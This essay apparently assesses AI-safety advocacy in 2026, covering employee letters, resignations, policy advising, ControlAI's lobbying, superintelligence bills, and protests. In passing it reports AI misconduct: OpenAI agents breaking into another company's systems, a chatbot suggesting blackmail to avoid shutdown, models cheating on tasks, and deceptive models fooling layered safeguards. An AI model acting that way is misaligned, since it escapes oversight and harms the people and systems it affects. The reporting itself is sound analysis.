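In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz admires the letter's drafting. It separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, uses "pace" instead of "pause", and doesn't spell out the danger of extinction, so people with very different views could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must slow the race to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

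The same drafting makes the letter weak evidence that staff can change a company's behaviour. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements of support, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. But supporting the letter did not require any company to train less. Grace had guessed that convinced leaders would slow down, but the leaders who signed asked a government to help make a joint slowdown possible.

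The letter may have been more useful to the people who signed it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. A worried engineer could now see that more than a thousand colleagues had signed, including senior managers. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the US government.

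### A workforce that decides, and has its own culture

Staff at AI companies are themselves decision-makers. A chief scientist can cancel a training run, and an ordinary employee on call can end a test, as someone at OpenAI could have done on 27 June. Company leaders also depend on researchers to carry out their orders. Karnofsky warns that people who have to install a safeguard they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and not its spirit. An advocate who persuaded only the chief executive might therefore get a rule that staff followed in a way that defeated its purpose.

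The culture these employees work in also influences what they think they can do. Transformer describes an industry in which researchers are quick to criticise companies whose safeguards seem too weak. But staff also feel pressure not to discuss extinction in public, and many have begun to describe their work as "crunchtime" or "endgame". These words come from an interview with a departing researcher, relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Someone who believes the endgame has begun may feel there is no time to investigate a strange alert.

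A company can change its formal rules faster than its culture. Under a new policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. But an employee might still keep quiet to avoid upsetting the team.

Employees have sometimes acted together on different issues. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier in 2026 nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed a letter about military uses of AI. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and the signatories urged them to resist. This was a harder request than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*,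 because agreeing to it might have meant giving up a contract.

### Employees who resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to pursue such AI.

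Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks, while those at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. His posts, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, also appealed directly to researchers at the companies. He asked them to use this moment to demand different conditions, rather than keep their heads down on the grounds that the technology was coming anyway. He thought warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pacing more feasible among American companies, but he was less hopeful about preventing a global race.

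The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger kept his job after publicly confirming his departing colleague's central charge, and a preference cascade depends on this kind of candour.

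A safety researcher had also quit Anthropic earlier in the year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger, and several researchers had left OpenAI over similar concerns. By early October Robert O'Callahan had resigned from Google, where he was helping to develop chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. thezvi reported that he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

These are still very few resignations compared with more than 1,100 signatures. Signing a letter alongside the chief executive is unlikely to damage anyone's career, while resigning means giving up a salary and any influence over the next model. Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A company can usually hire a replacement, so one resignation would affect it directly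 only if other employees followed or threatened to. So far, Coxon's resignation seems to have mostly affected the public and politicians.

### The case for and against staying

Some critics think that safety staff do harm by staying, because their presence lets a company look responsible while it builds more powerful models as quickly as before. They call this safetywashing. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as the "good guys", although all the companies are in the same race.

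Coxon's career gives this charge some support. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, then did pretraining research, which makes models more capable. If many others have done the same, Anthropic's safety work has helped it recruit people who speed up the race. One commenter on Karnofsky's post also complains that few people mention how rich senior figures at Anthropic will become if the company goes public.

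This work may also have led the field to neglect other efforts. Another commenter estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into plans built on company policies and tests for dangerous abilities, and argues that some of those people could have been telling policymakers that AI was already moving too fast. Others in the discussion thought the estimate was too high. Karnofsky replied that politicians had shown even less interest in a pause than in rules triggered by dangerous abilities.

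People who stay reply that they change what their companies build. Anthropic's classifiers are one example, and Transformer reports that safety researchers have also won significant computing power for alignment research. Safety-minded leaders' statements can also carry more weight because they come from a company. In February a commenter urged Anthropic to declare publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, although there is no sign that the comment influenced this.

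Both sides could be right about the facts, because safety staff can make each model less dangerous without delaying the next one. Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", and he rejects the view that humanity faces near-certain disaster unless companies adopt dramatically better safeguards than anyone now plans. On his view, a modest safeguard is worth having even if the company keeps racing. An advocate who thinks disaster is nearly certain without much stronger safeguards would consider a modest one almost worthless, and would see any help it gave the company's reputation as harmful.

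The reply also works better for some jobs than others. Someone who builds classifiers or investigates strange behaviour in models can point to a danger their work might reduce. O'Callahan's job was to make AI faster and cheaper, so he would have had to justify staying by pointing to what he could persuade his colleagues to do.

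## What approaches to governments have achieved

A government can impose the same rule on every AI company, which no chief executive or group of employees can do. Some advocates have sought such rules by quietly advising a few officials. Others openly tell as many legislators as they can that superintelligence might kill everyone, and ask them to take a public position.

### Quiet advice and how long its results lasted

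Transformer attributes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act to advocates who worked behind the scenes. The order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The British institute recruited experts from leading AI companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies. Advocates within EU regulatory bodies championed the Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

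Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. He could do this alone because Congress had never voted on it. The EU can change its Act only by passing another law, and in July 2026 such a law took effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to catastrophe, had applied since August 2025, so the delay was a smaller setback for advocates who fear extinction than it may appear.

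The institute has held up best. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and is still studying how models misbehave. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes its finding that as models improve, they may cheat on tasks in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. But the institute has no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. That may be one reason successive governments have found the institute easy to keep.

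### Advice that outsiders never see

The CeSIA co-founder guesses that about 90% of the policy work in administrations stays out of sight. CeSIA's own examples are modest. The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process, which sends AI companies a list of questions to answer in public. CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about the threshold at which a model's risks become unreasonable unless the company reduces them. A company can still answer that it has no such threshold, but officials and reporters will then know.

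The co-founder prefers this approach partly because of how the French government works. The EU has already passed the main law on AI, the French president appoints the prime minister, and only two or three people in the executive matter much for AI policy. Briefing them takes less time than persuading a parliament. In Britain, the prime minister comes from the legislature and backbenchers can force ministers to act, so the co-founder thinks briefing legislators makes more sense there. One risk of the approach in France is that an election can remove every official an adviser knows.

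A reader who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the larger successes listed in the co-founder's account. The co-founder then edited the account to say that CeSIA had not been in the room for most of these decisions, and accepted that public pressure may have created the opportunities that insiders used. The reader also pointed out that critics will correct a false claim in a public campaign, but an adviser who alienates the three or four officials who matter may harm every other advocate without anyone finding out why.

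CeSIA judges itself partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that officials have changed the adviser more than the reverse.

Insiders and outsiders also disagree about how much small measures help. Insiders tend to think that audits, incident reports and tests each catch some failures and together catch most of them. If five such safeguards would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But if a model that can deceive one of them can deceive them all, all five would miss it 20% of the time, as often as one alone. The co-founder accepts this problem, but hopes that an extra safeguard might catch a model misbehaving and so persuade governments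 to do more.

### ControlAI's plan, step by step

ControlAI describes its Direct Institutional Plan as designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies leading to it, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process and convincing them to take a position. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* explains how this works in Britain. Staff write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly, and later to start a debate or propose an amendment in Parliament.

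The statement is fairly easy to sign. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, so signatories don't have to say they fear it themselves. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls for the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI, but not for a ban.

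ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and has had about three full-time staff briefing UK politicians. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed on to its campaign. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians it met who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The House of Lords had held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium. In March 2026 Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency.

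The group is using the same method abroad. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI's Canadian statement goes further than the British one by calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois members among its signatories.

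To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain, including these three.

| Campaign | Support | Time | What politicians agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | A statement on superintelligence and regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Support for a climate and nature bill |
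| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | A referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | A motion for a binding climate law |

ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about twice as fast as Zero Hour, and on a much less familiar subject. The comparison comes from members of a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, so they may have chosen campaigns that make ControlAI look good. They also admit that the Big Ask got further, leading to the Climate Change Act of 2008 after about 200,000 people had written to their MPs. ControlAI's British supporters have sent over 10,000 emails, which brought in perhaps five to ten signatories. Briefings are a quicker way to collect signatures, but the Big Ask's letters may have shown MPs that voters cared, which briefings can't do.

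### Whether politicians lacked information

Alfour divides work with politicians into getting their attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest part, because lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive. In his experience, most had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that these subjects were too far outside the Overton window, and he takes the first 112 signatures as proof that the experts were wrong.

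He seems to be right on that narrow point, since politicians from several parties listened to the argument about extinction and many of them signed. It is much less clear that they needed only information. A politician who accepts a meeting about superintelligence may already be worried about AI, and a briefing from a campaigner persuades as well as informs, so the success rate doesn't show whether information alone led them to sign.

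One reader of Alfour's argument thought the signatures meant little. Only about 35 of the 112 signatories were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons, and 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about AI chatbots. Of five of the MPs the reader looked up at random, only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another reader suggested that informing politicians might be enough to get their names on a vague statement, but that they would have to accept the underlying view of AI to pass a law that would prevent people from making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wants to lead politicians through a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

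Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. That is about three quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, though they weren't necessarily the same people. So the objection that politicians will sign only vague statements looks too strong. The government still refused to back the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers, who could sign without risking a government job but could no longer set policy.

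The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the move of AI regulation from technology policy into national security matters more than whether Westminster passes a ban. Security officials are more willing to impose restrictions that hurt the economy. ControlAI's statement encourages this move by calling superintelligence a security threat, but the same officials might decide to build it first.

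### Bills against superintelligence

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. The government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that someone could use to develop such a system. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

ControlAI also advised on a similar American bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their versions in late September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems whose training takes at least 10^25 operations until the department had staff and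 safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, which partly answers Leicht's complaint that a movement can get stuck defending an outdated number.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If so, legislators who meant to stop a future machine might withdraw products that their voters use. Miotti wants something narrower than Sanders does, and argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing AI down would do nothing about extinction. ControlAI has shown both parties in Congress its own draft, which would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue.

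Both American bills were still in committee in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a ban to top the Democratic agenda from the first day. But Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto normally takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

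### Money and access on the other side

AI companies have much better access to ministers than advocates do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and DeepMind had 37 such meetings, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. A meeting doesn't prove influence, but a minister may have heard the industry's side dozens of times before a backbencher raises the risk of extinction.

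The AI industry also spends heavily on US elections. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes those who aren't. ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, but can't protect them from attack ads.

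AI safety advocates may soon have a lot of money too. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of frontier developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them to spend the money on politics. He warned in 2026 that only a few advocacy organisations in Washington could use this money, and that they mostly thought alike.

His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into a federal law that was easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan that mentioned school shootings but not the bill's safety measures. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears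 that other politicians will conclude that any new compromise on AI safety will lead to advertisements against them too.

He doesn't blame the group, which was betting that it would get a better deal later. By November the bet looked fairly good. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan was reworking a bill she had written with Obernolte so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. But Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and without Republican support the bill might not survive a veto. Leicht's larger point is that when a handful of organisations all make the same bet, no one is left to benefit if it fails, and that holds even if this bet pays off.

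### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord on "super intelligence". Under it, each company monitors its own models, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

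The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President J.D. Vance had once told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", a line Miotti quotes with approval. At the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

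The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Deadlines, which the Asilomar AI Principles lacked, make it easier to notice a broken promise, but a company that misses one faces only embarrassment.

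Under the accord, companies should make sure their models don't get into technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. That break-in may explain the accord's timing, and earlier advocacy may explain some of its contents, since advocates had long called for outside audits. None of the accord's four layers includes a request that companies slow down.

### Telling advice apart from events

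Many governments acted on AI in the second half of 2026, soon after both the break-in and a great deal of advocacy. Mynet attributes lawmakers' growing awareness largely to the break-in. Miotti credits the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon with getting the attention of lawmakers around the world, although his own organisation had spent 21 months briefing them.

The dates rule out some of these explanations. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws before the break-in, so it can't have caused them, even though the laws' sponsors called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The Lords debates and Sobel's shutdown amendment also came before the break-in. Sobel introduced his bill on the day Coxon resigned, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats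 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had reported Sanders' plan five days earlier. ControlAI has a good claim to credit for some of what happened in Parliament, because it supplied much of the wording and no dramatic incident had yet forced MPs to address the subject.

Events seem to explain the change in the White House better than advocacy does. In June 2026 Trump, who had repealed Biden's order, signed his own on advanced AI. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists its aims as reducing regulation and protecting computer systems against attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Anthropic had recently restricted Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of trusted partners. The CeSIA co-founder thinks Mythos and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did more to alert officials than any open letter. But an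 adviser may have drafted the measures that officials adopted once they were alarmed, and people outside the administration would have no way of knowing.

Choosing by lottery which legislators ControlAI briefs first would also separate the effect of the briefings from that of outside events, because both groups would see the same news. If 50 of 100 briefed legislators later voted for binding rules, and 30 of 100 not yet briefed did, the briefings would account for about 20 of the 50 votes. Votes or amendments would be better measures than signatures on ControlAI's own statement, because a politician can sign the statement and then forget about it.

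Three officials are too few to test advice by lottery, but an adviser who works privately could deposit each memo with a neutral archive on the day of sending it. If a government later adopted an unusual detail that appeared in a memo and in no earlier document, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence. Drafts that predated an incident would show that the incident had not prompted the work, and former officials could say whose advice they had used. The archive would also have to keep the memos that governments ignored, because otherwise advisers could cite only the one in 50 that worked.

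## What public campaigns on AI risk have achieved

Public campaigners usually publish how many views, signatures and marchers they attract, so their reach is much easier to judge than a private adviser's. It is about as hard to tell whether a campaigner has changed a vote or a company's plans as whether an adviser has.

| Campaign | Audience | Request | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI companies, then governments if companies refused | A six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Over 30,000 signatures |
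| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Anyone | To treat the risk as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and company heads |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | AI company leaders | To stop the race | Three strikers outside company offices |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | General readers | An international halt to superintelligence | A bestseller |
| Street protests, 2025–26 | AI companies, later two presidents | A mutual pause, later a treaty | Up to about 350 people in San Francisco |
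| Sponsored videos, 2025–26 | YouTube and TikTok viewers | Varied, sometimes nothing | Up to 1.8 million views for one ControlAI sponsorship |
| Team Human, October 2026 | Subscribers to popular channels | A global slowdown by international agreement | 300 million combined subscriptions |

The biggest numbers don't reflect the most committed support. People can subscribe to a science channel without having any opinion about AI, whereas a hunger striker risks lasting harm.

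### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

The March 2023 letter failed in its immediate aim, because no company paused. The statement on extinction two months later made no specific request, but politicians can still use it. In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a federal AI agency like the one that had overseen nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he argued that company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed statements comparing the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. He probably meant the extinction statement, which mentions nuclear war. A company that opposed such an agency would have to explain why its chief executive had signed it.

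Protests have grown, though from almost nothing. PauseAI, a network of local groups, drew only a few dozen people to a London protest in summer 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, about 300 came in February 2026, when PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched through London again that November.

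In San Francisco, by contrast, turnout fell. About 350 people rallied outside OpenAI in July 2026, according to rf-news' *San Francisco*, but only about 150 came in November, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, despite weeks of alarming news in between. The November organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so some people may have protested elsewhere, but concern about AI had clearly spread much further than willingness to march.

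The protesters had also moved from asking chief executives for a mutual pause in March to wanting the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence in November, because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet. Although companies cannot sign treaties, the protesters still gathered outside OpenAI.

The three hunger strikers of September 2025 got press coverage, but none of the companies agreed to stop. One of the strikers, Michaël Trazzi, later founded Stop the AI Race, which organised the November rallies. The strikes' main effect may have been to give the movement an organiser.

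Counts of views and votes don't measure some effects on individuals. Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 and taken an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary. He said the world was at risk, but he could have got that idea from a campaign, a friend or the news.

### Paying for viewers

When The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* looked into paid work with video makers, ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One video ControlAI paid another channel to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, had 1.8 million.

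Sponsors can buy attention this way, but not agreement. Green told the paper that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is "silly". Viewers who trust him may come to the same view.

View counts also depend heavily on a video's title. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views.

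Advocates have put a lot of money into public campaigns. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In July 2026 nearly 60 people moved to Berkeley for Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped to fund. They had to post a short video every day, on almost any subject. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes the organisers' theory of change as "a bit nebulous".

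### What campaigners ask viewers to do

Some people in AI safety complain that these projects attract millions of viewers but don't ask them to do anything political. The Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign of February 2026 asked for only a little more. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes one advertisement about children growing up without human friends and teachers, and another about the hands that built America, which ends with the words "regulate AI". Leicht warned about vague requests like this one, and a viewer who agreed with it still wouldn't know what to do.

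The request matters because each member of the US House of Representatives may receive only a few letters. If one in every 1,000 views of the SciShow episode led someone to write to a member, that would produce 1,800 letters, or about four for each of the 435 members, even if every viewer were American. An aide might notice four letters asking for support on a particular vote that week, but probably not four saying that AI is frightening.

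Spartz and two others founded Team Human. More than 60 well-known video makers lead the campaign, including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. In October 2026, they asked followers to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) adds that the campaign wants governments to monitor specialised chips, restrict when and how companies build advanced systems, and create an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

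These are real political demands, though no single legislator can meet them and the statement doesn't name a bill. Diario TI also points out that the 300 million subscriptions may count the same person several times, and that subscribers haven't necessarily signed. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign and separately sponsors some videos on AI safety, promised to deliver the signatures to legislators in Washington and Brussels that autumn. Until legislators respond, supporters can only hope that the campaign will affect policy.

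### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025, Trump's budget bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI models for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The vote is one of the few clear decisions that public opposition to the AI industry seems to have influenced.

Leicht credits existing populist opposition, and says in a footnote that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside the push led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Leicht was arguing against building a safety movement at the time, so he had a reason to play down PauseAI's part. But Güldağ's *ABD’de ara seçimin merkezine ‘yapay zeka’ oturacak* also credits Republicans, naming Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. PauseAI was a small group in 2025, while Bannon had a daily audience of Trump supporters whom Republican senators could not easily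 ignore.

State officials also had a reason to object that was unrelated to populism or extinction, because the clause would have taken away some of their power. Shortly before the vote, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She first negotiated a weaker five-year version of the clause with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole clause. After the compromise collapsed, the clause's supporters had little to gain from voting for it and losing, so the margin probably overstates how strongly many of the 99 senators opposed it.

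Leicht seems to be right about who did most of the work. AI safety advocates still benefited, because California and New York were free to pass laws on frontier AI later that year. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that opposition from groups like Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, reduced the laws' penalties and the companies' exposure to lawsuits. California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation phase at the time.

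According to a Politico account relayed in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), the attempt to block state laws also provoked technology policy veterans, consumer groups and wealthy AI engineers into forming the alliance that later campaigned in the 2026 elections. By that account, the industry's attempt did more to organise its opponents than any of the marches had.

### Whether campaigners had prepared Congress

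Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026). Cruz, who had championed the ban on state AI laws a year earlier, called them "highly concerning" on television. Three days after the resignation, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

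Casar is the best evidence that a public campaign had reached a legislator before Coxon's resignation. According to thezvi, he came to believe in the risk of extinction directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) shows that he was already working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a ban on superintelligence two days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't explain his position.

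The Hugging Face break-in, which had become public in July, is harder to rule out. Casar also had other grievances against the industry. In the interview that Common Dreams describes, he attacked Altman over jobs and compared technology billionaires to the robber barons of the Gilded Age. The book may have given a politician who already distrusted AI companies a specific demand to make. That would still be a considerable achievement, but the book probably couldn't have done the same for a legislator who admired those companies.

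Sanders learned about the subject partly in private. He met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute's offices in February 2026, Transformer reports. The bill's other sponsor came to their work through a bookshop.

Other members had also taken positions early. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Representative Don Beyer endorsed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence in October 2025, nearly a year before the resignation. Representative Ted Lieu already had a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, and he called Coxon's posts "exhibit number 739" in favour of passing it.

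Most members of Congress seem to have been much less prepared. Soares had arranged to meet one representative in Washington that September, but about six came and asked how much time they had and what they should do. He told the magazine Intelligencer, in a passage thezvi quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention and that they seemed to be asking these questions for the first time. Campaigners evidently hadn't taught these members the basics, but the campaigns had made Soares well known enough for members to seek him out.

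Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent researcher than Coxon, gave a roughly comparable warning in 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the danger. A bipartisan Senate group published a report on AI the following year, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By 2026 some legislators had bills ready, and campaigners may deserve part of the credit. But by then people could also point to AI agents that had broken into another company, which nobody could do in 2023. AP quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment".

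Some senators had learned a good deal within weeks. According to a spectator quoted by thezvi, most senators at a hearing on rogue AI understood terms such as "misalignment" and knew details of the Hugging Face incident. One asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The spectator was an enthusiast, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

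All this attention produced few decisions. Sanger and Volz reported "almost no substantive response" in mid-September in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. The House had only four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders had not treated the warnings as urgent. Even a senior Democratic committee member told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, so that their own staff would not have to learn about it.

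### The case for a wider coalition

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that AI safety advocates can never match the industry's money unless they join forces with larger groups of voters. He told Transformer that Congress will write laws on AI regardless, and that whoever organises will shape them. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, imagines a family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman thinks advocates should take up all of these concerns, since almost nobody's worries about AI start with extinction.

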